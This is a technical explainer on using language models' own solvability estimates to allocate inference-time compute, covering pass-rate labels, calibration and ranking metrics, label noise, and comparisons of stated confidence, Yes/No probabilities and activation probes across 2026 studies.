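# Can a language model's estimate of whether it will solve a problem guide how much compute it spends?

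## Solvability, calibration and the decision about compute

A large language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation. Developers get better results on hard problems by letting a model use more computation when it is run, either to reason at length before answering or to make many separate attempts at the same problem. Researchers call this computation inference-time or test-time compute. Extra compute helps on some problems and is wasted on others, so whoever runs the model has to decide how much each problem gets. The obvious guide is a solvability estimate, which is a prediction of how likely the model is to solve a given problem. The estimate may come from the model itself, from its internal activity or from its past record.

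### One budget, 68 problems

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, with a spending limit of $300 per attempt. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. One pass over the whole set costs about $20,000. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

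Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra on the same conjectures again, less systematically and sometimes with more money per attempt. It resolved number 74 in six of six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each, and number 126 in four of four. It resolved numbers 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each, and number 1, which dates from 1931, in two of four, for $405 and $1,384. Another 172 attempts, on 56 other conjectures, resolved none of them. The total cost exceeded $220,000.

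Anyone with that budget has four options for each conjecture. A single attempt is enough for number 74, and number 548 needs several. Number 1 needs a longer attempt, since both of its successful runs cost at least $300. For the 56 conjectures that were never resolved, the best choice in hindsight was no attempt at all. The cheapest successful runs on the five resolved conjectures cost $1,586 together, less than 1% of what it took to find them. No forecast could reduce spending that far, because the figure assumes picking the lucky runs as well as the right conjectures, but a forecast could still bring the total well below $220,000.

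When current models choose how to divide their compute among problems, they miss some of the possible gain. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models sets of six problems under one shared budget. They then computed the best allocation they could from the same model's separate runs on each problem, with the option of giving a problem nothing. This allocation scored higher than the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, setting, budget and subject, and tied in the other. Part of the gap is due to hindsight, since no model has the results of those runs before it starts. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*. Models predict their own success better than chance, but they often don't use that information even when they have it.

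### The pass rate

Language models pick tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. The pass rate is the probability that one attempt by a given model, under given settings, solves a given problem. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, call it expected accuracy and define it as the share of correct answers as the number of attempts goes to infinity. Researchers estimate the pass rate from a finite number of attempts.

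Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Nice Fold or Hero Call* that the pass rate is a property of the policy, meaning the model as it currently behaves, rather than of the problem. During training, a problem's pass rate can go from near zero to positive even though the problem stays the same.

The spending limit matters just as much. Astra disproved conjecture number 1 in the main benchmark run, but the software had calculated the spending using another model's lower prices. At Astra's real prices the run had cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The same proof would count as a success under a $405 limit but not under a $300 one. This effect is common on long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget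 of 10 million tokens or more.

Submission and feedback rules also affect pass rates. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeatedly, with or without feedback on whether each submission was correct. Repeated submission raised scores on all five benchmarks where they studied it. The feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. A pass rate is hard to use unless it is reported with the model, the token limit and the feedback rules.

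### What "difficult" can mean

People use the word "difficulty" for at least four different things, and a budget can go wrong by mixing them up.

Human difficulty is how hard people find a problem, which testers can estimate from the results of large groups of students. It is only loosely related to how hard models find the problem. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models were generally more accurate on items where more human judgments were correct, but GPT-5.6 Sol still solved 72.5% of the 43 items where all three human judgments were wrong. The link can also weaken as a model gets more compute. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the internal activity of the open model GPT-OSS-20B to predict how hard it would find competition problems that had difficulty scores based on student results. As the model's reasoning effort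 was raised from low to high, the correlation between these predictions and the student scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

The pass rate is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, while pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts does. For independent attempts at a problem with pass rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a pass rate of 2%, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of including a correct one, but solving the problem this way requires a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests, that can identify the correct attempt. Two sets of problems with the same average pass rate can have different pass@k. If every problem in one set has a pass rate of 0.5, while half the problems in another have a pass rate of 1 and the rest have a pass rate of 0, four attempts per problem solve 94% of the first set and 50% of the second.

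Finally, a problem may have no solution. FrontierMath: Open Problems, an earlier benchmark, asks for mathematical objects that a program can check. Its makers estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Their own benchmark mostly avoids this because disproving a false conjecture also counts as a solution. The exception would be a conjecture that can be neither proved nor refuted from Lean's axioms.

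Failed attempts alone don't show whether a problem has no solution or is just beyond the current model. Zhou and colleagues call a problem unsolvable when all 16 sampled attempts fail, and they state explicitly that this indicates a mismatch with the model's capability and implies nothing about whether a solution exists. The distinction hardly matters when deciding how much compute to spend today, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether to try again with next year's model. Four of the five models in *FrontierMath Erdős* failed on every conjecture, including the two that Astra went on to resolve every time.

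### Scoring an estimate

A solvability estimate is about the problem, and the model makes it before writing an answer. Much of the literature instead studies the confidence a model reports in an answer it has already written. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by the information available. A solvability estimate is based on the problem alone, while confidence in an answer is also based on the reasoning and the answer itself. Only a solvability estimate can be used to decide whether to start. The same few metrics apply to both.

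A model's estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that it solves 70% of the problems it rates at 70%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. It sorts the predictions into bins, takes the absolute gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size, so a perfect score is zero.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and result, so lower is better. The result can be either the outcome of one attempt (0 or 1) or the pass rate, and scores computed in these two ways are not comparable. For a problem with pass rate p and estimate s, the expected squared error against a single outcome is (s − p)² + p(1 − p). Yang and colleagues prove this decomposition for whole datasets. The term p(1 − p) comes from the randomness of the attempt, so it remains even when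 the estimate is perfect. It reaches 0.25 for a problem that the model solves half the time.

AUROC measures discrimination. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every estimate leaves it unchanged. A score of 1 can be unattainable, though. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a predictor given each question's exact difficulty, but no information about the answers, reached 0.83 and fell short of 1 because of luck in the individual attempts.

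Rank correlation, usually Spearman's coefficient, compares the estimated order of the problems with their order by true pass rate. It runs from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

### Ten invented problems

Suppose a model faces ten problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. One estimator outputs the true pass rates. A second outputs 0.4 for every problem. A third ranks the problems correctly but overestimates each pass rate by half its distance from 1, so 0.9 becomes 0.95 and 0 becomes 0.5.

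In one decision, there is money for three attempts, each on a different problem. In a second decision, attempts are unlimited, but each costs 1 unit and a solution is worth 4, so a first attempt makes sense only if the pass rate is above 0.25.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier score (against pass rate) | AUROC | Expected solutions from three attempts | Net return at a price of 1 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
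| True pass rates | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0.124 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Right order, inflated | 0.30 | 0.121 | 0.91 | 2.6 | 6.0 |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 40% of the attempts it rates at 0.4 succeed, but using it to choose three problems is no better than choosing at random. The inflated estimator is very poorly calibrated, yet it works as well for choosing problems as the true probabilities of success. Their Brier scores are almost the same, so those scores alone aren't enough to decide which estimator to use.

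When each attempt carries a penalty, the inflated estimator loses its advantage. It rates even the impossible problems at 0.5, above the threshold of 0.25, so it leads the model to make all ten attempts when only five are worth making. The constant estimator does the same.

Ranking the problems correctly is enough when the number of attempts is fixed and a system only has to choose which problems get them, or when it sends the hardest tenth of its queries to a more expensive model. Lugoloobi and colleagues score their success-rate estimates by rank correlation for this reason. The absolute level of an estimate matters when the system has to weigh it against a price, a threshold for giving up, or another use of the same money. A second attempt at the 0.6 problem adds 0.24 expected solutions, while a first attempt at the 0.2 problem adds 0.2. With the inflated estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, those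 gains appear to be 0.16 and 0.6, so the first attempt at the harder problem wrongly looks better, even though the estimates rank the problems correctly.

Probability estimates that are consistently too high or too low are easier to correct than estimates that rank problems in the wrong order. Using problems with known results, a developer can fit a rising curve that maps stated probabilities to observed ones, a method called isotonic regression. Yang and colleagues did this for the open model Qwen3-8B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.41 against the pass rate, worse than the 0.28 for random numbers, and the correction lowered it to 0.13. The method cannot rank problems if the estimator gives them all the same probability.

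Real models come close to that constant. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three open reasoning models for their confidence after each answer, and fewer than 5% of the values were below 0.5. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration lowered its ECE but did not raise its AUROC. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

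### Where the question came from

For language models, the idea of predicting success from the question alone goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). They worked at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, which are small and weak by present standards. They defined P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", as the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA and trained the model, through an added output, to predict, before writing any answer, the share that was correct.

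On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 and was well calibrated. On other kinds of task, its predictions could rank problems well and still be too high or too low overall. When trained only on trivia, it had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, higher than on trivia itself, but a worse Brier score (0.194 against 0.151). On LAMBADA, a task of completing passages of text, its predictions were uniformly low and its Brier score was 0.431, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Adding LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming problems to the training brought the LAMBADA score down to 0.108, so unfamiliar material caused much of the failure.

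Kadavath and colleagues also worried that their model might have learned which questions are hard in general rather than anything about itself. To test this, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Each also seemed to generalise better after training on its own record than on the other model's, though that effect was small.

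## How sampled attempts become a solvability label

Researchers estimate a model's pass rate on a problem by running the model on it K times, grading each attempt as right or wrong, and dividing the number of successes by K. The resulting fraction is the problem's label. Developers train estimators to predict these labels and then score the estimators against them, so errors in the labels affect both training and evaluation.

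### The error in a label

If the K attempts are independent, the label equals the pass rate p on average, and its variance is p(1 − p)/K. The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how far the label typically falls from p.

| Attempts (K) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.1 | Chance of no success at p = 0.01 | 95% upper bound on p after no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
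| 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 95% | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 85% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 37% | 0.030 |
| 128 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 28% | 0.023 |

If a model solves a problem half the time, five attempts give a label of 0.2 or lower, or 0.8 or higher, more than a third of the time. With 16 attempts, the label almost always falls between 0.25 and 0.75, which is enough to distinguish the problem from a trivial one but not from one with a pass rate of 0.6. With 100 attempts, the label is within about 0.1 of the true pass rate 95% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 384.

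Yang and colleagues chose 100 attempts per problem. To check that choice, they took 200 attempts per problem, drew smaller subsets at random and rescored their estimators on each subset. For most pairs of model and dataset, the estimators' scores and ranking were stable by 100 attempts, and often with fewer.

Noisy labels also make every estimator look worse than it is. When a label comes from K attempts, the Brier score is too high by p(1 − p)/K on average. When p = 0.5, the excess is 0.05 with five attempts and 0.0025 with a hundred. Yang and colleagues remove it by subtracting p̂(1 − p̂)/(K − 1), where p̂ is the label. The correction is the same for every estimator, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it matters when comparing Brier scores from studies that used different numbers of attempts.

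Training an estimator takes far fewer attempts per problem than this. Yang and colleagues trained probes, small predictors that read a model's internal activations, on labels from 10 attempts instead of 100. On two datasets and three models, the results were about the same, and the 10-attempt labels did slightly better in four of the six comparisons. This is probably because individual labels err in both directions, so the errors largely cancel over some 7,500 training problems. An error in the label still matters when deciding whether to continue with one particular problem, because no other labels offset it.

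### Predicting one answer and predicting the pass rate

A model's confidence in a particular answer differs from a solvability estimate, even when both are perfect. Perfect confidence is 1 or 0, because the answer is either right or wrong, while a perfect solvability estimate equals p, the chance that a sampled attempt is right. The two match only if the model is always right or always wrong on the problem. Yang and colleagues sampled one answer per trivia question from the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Among the questions it got wrong, the pass rates covered the whole range from 0 to 1.

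When an estimate is scored against single answers, the p(1 − p) term in Yang and colleagues' decomposition, which is the variance of correctness, can account for most of the Brier score. Suppose a problem has p = 0.7 and the estimate is 0.6. A single answer is right 70% of the time, for a squared error of 0.16, and wrong 30% of the time, for a squared error of 0.36, so the average is 0.22. Chance variation between answers accounts for 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 of that, and the error in the estimate itself accounts for the remaining (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01.

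This luck penalises all estimators equally on average, but it may not in any one draw. Yang and colleagues simulated 100,000 draws of one answer per problem and checked which of three estimators scored best in each draw. In 6 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, the best estimator could differ from the one that scored best with 100 attempts per problem. For gpt-oss-20b on the mathematics dataset MATH-500, this happened in 12.3% of draws.

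The mismatch grows when the goal is to predict pass@k. Yang and colleagues put each estimate into the pass@k formula in place of the true pass rate, then compared the forecast with the measured pass@k. One set of forecasts used a perfect single-answer label, which correctly records whether one sampled answer is right. The forecast is then 1 for every k if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Another set used a probe trained on pass rates, which makes mistakes but can output intermediate values. The table gives the mean squared error of each set.

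| Model and problems | Perfect single-answer label, k = 1 | Probe, k = 1 | Perfect single-answer label, k = 64 | Probe, k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.154 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, AIME | 0.097 | 0.109 | 0.340 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.417 | 0.299 |
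| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.222 | 0.058 |

The probe wins 18 of 24 comparisons when k = 4 and k = 16 are included, and all six at k = 64. The single-answer label gets worse as k grows because a model that fails a problem once would often solve it within 64 tries. Even when the probe wins, its forecasts can be poor. Its error of 0.299 for Qwen3-8B on AIME means that its forecasts typically miss by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

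Even the true label must be computed carefully when k is large. If 1 of 100 attempts succeeds, putting 0.01 into the formula gives a pass@64 of 0.47. The standard unbiased estimator instead computes the probability that 64 attempts drawn at random from those 100 include the successful one, which is 0.64. This estimator requires at least k attempts.

### When every attempt fails

The usual error formula is misleading for a label of 0, because putting 0 in place of p gives a standard error of 0, as if 16 failures had proved the problem impossible. The chance of K failures in a row is (1 − p)^K, so for a problem with a pass rate of 1%, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time, and all 128 attempts fail 28% of the time. The 95% upper bound in the first table, roughly 3/K, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%.

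If p were exactly at the upper bound, another K attempts would include a success 95% of the time. So K failures alone can't rule out that the model would very probably solve the problem with K more attempts.

Any tighter conclusion requires information about other problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then updates on the results. After eight failures, the average estimated pass rate is 0.1 instead of 0. This assumption is convenient for weighting problems during training, but it is too optimistic about hard problems. It implies that about half of all problems with no success in K attempts would be solved in another K, and the measured shares are much lower.

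### Forecasting many attempts from a few

A better starting assumption can come from the data. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) forecast pass@k for a whole dataset at values of k far larger than the number of attempts they could sample per problem. They model the pass rates as draws from a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. When α is below 1, pass rates cluster near zero, and more of them do so as α gets smaller. Given a problem's pass rate p, its number of successes is binomial. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve to forecast pass@k.

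If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, the method treats this as evidence that p is low, but as weaker evidence than a hundred failures would be. An older approach treated each problem's fraction of successes as its true pass rate, sorted the fractions into bins and fitted a Beta curve to the bins. When Kazdan and colleagues tried this on 10,000 simulated problems with pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted curve put far too much weight near zero.

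The most common older method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, and extends it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the fitted points aren't independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some are much noisier than others. The relationship may also not be linear. If the share of unsolved problems is the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly and a small term that shrinks slowly, a fit to small k captures the large term, but the small term determines the share at large k.

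With a total budget of 10,000 attempts, their forecasts followed the true curve far better than the older methods did. They measured the true curve with 10,000 attempts on every problem. They also changed how they allocate attempts, sending each new one to the problem that looks hardest and has had the fewest tries, because for large k the model will solve a problem whether its pass rate is 0.25 or 0.75. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the best number of attempts on a problem with pass rate p is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k − 1)), which peaks at p = 1/(2k). The most informative problems for forecasting pass@100 therefore have a pass rate of about 0.5%. The gain from this rule was large on simulated data with many easy problems and a few very hard ones, but hard to isolate on their real datasets.

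A Beta distribution assigns zero probability to a pass rate of exactly zero, so it implies that enough attempts would eventually solve every problem. This is false for a dataset that has wrong answer keys or problems the language model cannot solve. A handful of attempts per problem can't distinguish problems with a pass rate of zero from ones with pass rates around 0.1%.

### Do zero labels hold up?

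Two studies ran more attempts on problems labeled zero, meaning no sampled attempt had succeeded, and their results seem to conflict. Zhou and colleagues ran up to 32 attempts per problem with two models on four benchmarks. Of the problems unsolved after 8 attempts, 19.31% were solved by attempt 16. Of those still unsolved after 16, only 0.43% were solved by attempt 24, and none of the rest were solved by attempt 32. They concluded that 16 attempts are enough to determine which problems a model can solve.

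Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, collected 1,000 mathematics problems that the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They then ran ten new batches of 128 attempts per problem, and the model solved an average of 19.5% of the problems per batch, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between batches. On Omni-MATH 2 problems filtered the same way, the figure was 11.3%. They also tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on problems from the MATH benchmark that had gone unsolved in 100 attempts, and the models solved between 11% and 18% of them in 50 new attempts.

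Much of the contrast comes from the number of extra attempts, which was 8 in one study and 128 in the other. On the 1,000 hard problems, a single fresh attempt succeeds 0.23% of the time on average, so eight attempts per problem can solve at most 1.8% of them. When checked with eight extra attempts, a label based on 128 failures looks nearly as stable as Zhou and colleagues' labels based on 16.

The Beta model lets us compare the two studies on equal terms. After b failures, if β is small next to b, n more attempts will solve about 1 − (b/(b + n))^α of the remaining problems. Zhou and colleagues' 19.31%, from doubling 8 attempts to 16, corresponds to an α of about 0.31. With that α, the formula predicts that doubling from 128 to 256 will also solve 19% of the remaining problems, almost exactly what Labiad and colleagues found. The agreement between different models and problems is partly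 coincidence, but the same α also predicts Labiad and colleagues' results at other budgets. It gives 0.24% for one fresh attempt (they measured 0.23%) and 12% for 64 attempts (they measured 11.4%). A smooth spread of low pass rates would therefore be enough for 128 fresh attempts to overturn a fifth of the zero labels.

The 0.43% figure doesn't fit, because with α at 0.31, going from 16 attempts to 24 should have overturned about 12% of the zero labels. The percentages match 56 overturned labels out of 290, followed by 1 out of 234, so the 0.43% probably comes from a single problem. But small numbers alone can't explain the difference, since 12% of 234 would be 28 problems.

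The choice of benchmarks could explain some of it. A quarter of the problems come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question, so blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A model that guesses will fairly often fail 8 times in a row but very rarely 16 times, so guessed questions produce many early successes and then almost none. But even if both models had guessed on every GPQA question, the result would be about 36 overturned labels followed by 4. The difference in models could also matter, because Zhou and colleagues tested models that reason for up to 16,384 tokens, and these may be more consistent across attempts than a model whose answers stop at 4,096.

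Independent attempts are unlikely to produce a drop as steep as the reported one. For eight more attempts to cut the count from 56 to 1, the problems involved would need pass rates near 0.4. But a problem with that pass rate fails its first eight attempts less than 2% of the time, so 56 such cases would take more than 3,000 problems. The four benchmarks and two models supply only 1,536 pairs of problem and model, and about two thirds of those pairs come from a benchmark where the models average around 90%. Until someone repeats the measurement, the 0.43% is a weak reason to treat 16 failures as final.

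Zhou and colleagues accept that 16 attempts will miss some problems with very low pass rates, but argue that little is lost because further attempts at such problems rarely succeed. That argument is sound for the next few attempts, but over 128 attempts it depends on how much a solution is worth relative to the compute used. Labiad and colleagues' model needed roughly 660 attempts for each of the hard problems it solved, which is far too many for homework but could be worthwhile for an open conjecture.

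### Labels that go out of date

A label describes one model under one set of conditions, and it may no longer hold when either changes. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, has little effect on the label. When Yang and colleagues lowered it for gpt-oss-20b from 1.0 to 0.25, average accuracy on trivia changed by less than one percentage point, and the old and new pass rates had a rank correlation of 0.92. The correlation was only 0.64 on the school mathematics set GSM8K, but nearly all pass rates there are close to 1, so tiny changes alter the ranking.

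Changing the prompt can have a much larger effect. Labiad and colleagues trained a small model to write short hints for each problem, such as a substitution to try, and divided the same 128 attempts among up to ten hints. The share of the 1,000 "unsolvable" problems that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved rose from 19.0% to 39.2%. Hints written for other problems raised it only to 23.9%, so most of the gain came from the content of the hints. Llama-3.3-70B solved 6.2% of these problems in a single attempt without hints.

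Training changes labels fastest. Chen and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewards answers a checker accepts. The share of training problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so labels from the start of training would have been badly wrong by the end. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, and a larger number that it had once solved became unsolvable. These individual changes are partly due to chance in resampling, as the 128-attempt experiment shows, but the averages are more reliable. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@256 on two harder benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%.

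A developer who uses labels during training therefore has to keep recomputing them. Zhou and colleagues, who train a model to give up on hopeless problems, recompute each label from 16 new attempts whenever the problem comes up. If the model gives up all 16 times, it has no successes, so the label stays at 0 and the model learns to keep giving up. To prevent this, they force one of the 16 to be a real attempt.

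### Errors in grading

More attempts reduce sampling error but not grading errors. If the grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers and rejects a fraction m of right ones, the label converges on p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f instead of p. An f of 1% has little effect on the label for a problem in the middle of the range. For an impossible problem, it gives a 15% chance of at least one false success in 16 attempts and a 72% chance in 128. If the answer key is wrong, a problem the model solves correctly every time gets a label of 0 instead.

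Grading errors could account for a good part of the 19.5%. Labiad and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct grade its own answers against the answer key, because simple text matching rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. If it wrongly accepted one in 600 wrong answers at random, a fifth of the problems would look solved after 128 attempts even if the model had solved none of them. Random errors at that rate would give a single-attempt success rate of 0.17%, below the measured 0.23%, so they can't account for everything. Checking the accepted answers by hand would show how many were wrong.

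Strict graders cause errors too. In mathematics benchmarks the model usually has to put its final answer in a box, and Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matched the answer key. This looser rule raised the untrained model's scores on all their benchmarks, so some of its apparent failures were only formatting errors. The rule also accepts a response that boxes the right answer and then abandons it for a wrong one.

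## Reading an estimate before the model starts

Deciding whether to attempt a new problem requires an estimate made from the problem alone, using much less compute than solving it would. Repeated attempts can't inform this decision because they have already used the compute. Researchers get an estimate by asking the model to state its probability of success, by measuring the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether it can solve the problem, or by training a probe on its internal activity.

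### Asking the model

Yang and colleagues show the model a problem and ask how likely it is to answer correctly. They list ten probability ranges in the prompt, each with a description, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", and instruct the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number. The method works on any model, including one available only through a commercial interface, and needs no training data. The drawback is that this reasoning often takes hundreds of tokens.

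That prompt doesn't stop the model from working out the answer first, in which case the estimate is partly based on an attempt. To guard against this, the prompt in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) tells the open model gpt-oss-120b not to solve the problem or compute any intermediate steps, and the software cuts the reply off at 256 tokens. The prompt also specifies that the attempt will be a single pass with no tools, self-correction or collaboration. Pass rates depend on such conditions, and if a prompt leaves them out, the model has to guess them.

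Asking a yes-or-no question usually takes less compute than asking the model to state a probability. Yang and colleagues ask the model whether it is able to answer correctly and allow only "Yes" or "No". Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could pick. The estimate is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", whichever word the model picks. If "Yes" has 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the estimate is 0.75. The method requires access to the token probabilities and, for most models, generates only one token. For gpt-oss-20b it took as much compute as a stated probability, presumably because that model reasons before it answers anything.

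### Probing the activations

As a model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations at the last token of the prompt are the natural place to look for an estimate, because they draw on the whole prompt and the model uses them to produce its first word of output.

Yang and colleagues run the model once over each training problem and average the last token's activations across all layers. They label each problem with the model's pass rate over 100 attempts. The probe multiplies each averaged number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. A probe with two layers did no better. The trained probe adds less computation than one token requires, because the model has to process the prompt anyway. Labeling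 takes far more computation, since 100 attempts at each of 7,473 training questions from TriviaQA comes to almost 750,000 attempts, although labels from ten attempts per question worked about as well.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a simpler method. They average the activations over all questions that the model answered correctly, do the same for the questions it got wrong, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction in activation space, and a new question's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability. Computing the direction from 160 questions was enough for a robust result, and 2,560 questions worked as well as 48,540.

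All probes need access to the model's activations. The developer of a closed model can train one, but its customers can't.

### What an estimate has to beat

A probe could score well by picking up something trivial, such as the length of the problem. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested for this on 444 programming tasks with the small open model Qwen3-4B. A probe predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657. Di Cicco then subtracted the part of each activation predicted by prompt length and retrained the probe on the remainder, which still gave an AUROC of 0.842.

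Length explains little of that result, but other features of the text might explain more. Lugoloobi and colleagues also compare their probes with a predictor that uses only word frequencies, with less weight on words that are common everywhere, and none of the model's activations. On programming tasks from the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench, they tested how well each method predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed. For two small coding models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for word frequencies. For a third model, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, word frequencies did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81. Without this comparison, a probe's high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model holds information about itself.

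Brier scores need a different check. Yang and colleagues use random guessing as their baseline, but the sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about a particular problem is the dataset's average pass rate, which is much harder to beat. The Brier score of always guessing that average is the variance V of the pass rates. Random guesses spread evenly between 0 and 1 score 1/3 − m(1 − m) + V on average, where m is the average pass rate, so V can be estimated from the reported accuracies and the scores for random guessing.

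### How the methods compare

Yang and colleagues tested the three methods on three open models and seven datasets, with 100 attempts per problem as the reference. They also recalibrated the stated probabilities and the Yes/No estimates with isotonic regression. This procedure groups training problems by estimate and calculates each group's average pass rate. Where the average falls as the estimate rises, it merges neighbouring groups until the average never falls. Suppose a model passes 20% of the problems it rates at 0.7, 40% of those at 0.8, 30% of those at 0.9 and 60% of those at 1.0. The groups at 0.8 and 0.9 are out of order, so they merge. If they are equally large, a new problem rated at either value gets an estimate of 0.35.

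The table gives Brier scores against the pass rate for three of the datasets. The constant guesses are approximate.

| Model and problems | Random guess | Constant guess | Stated | Stated, recalibrated | Yes/No | Yes/No, recalibrated | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.275 | 0.19 | 0.272 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.294 | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.139 | 0.052 | 0.037 |
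| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, AIME | 0.246 | 0.16 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.179 | 0.176 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.287 | 0.19 | 0.246 | 0.166 | 0.325 | 0.148 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.278 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.082 | 0.112 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.280 | 0.11 | 0.409 | 0.133 | 0.473 | 0.090 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.264 | 0.16 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.244 | 0.142 | 0.103 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.306 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
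| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.237 | 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.055 | 0.145 | 0.085 | 0.097 |

Probes scored best on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five of seven for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence scored best on all seven, usually after recalibration. Qwen3-8B's raw stated confidence was worse than random guessing on AIME, the science test GPQA, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

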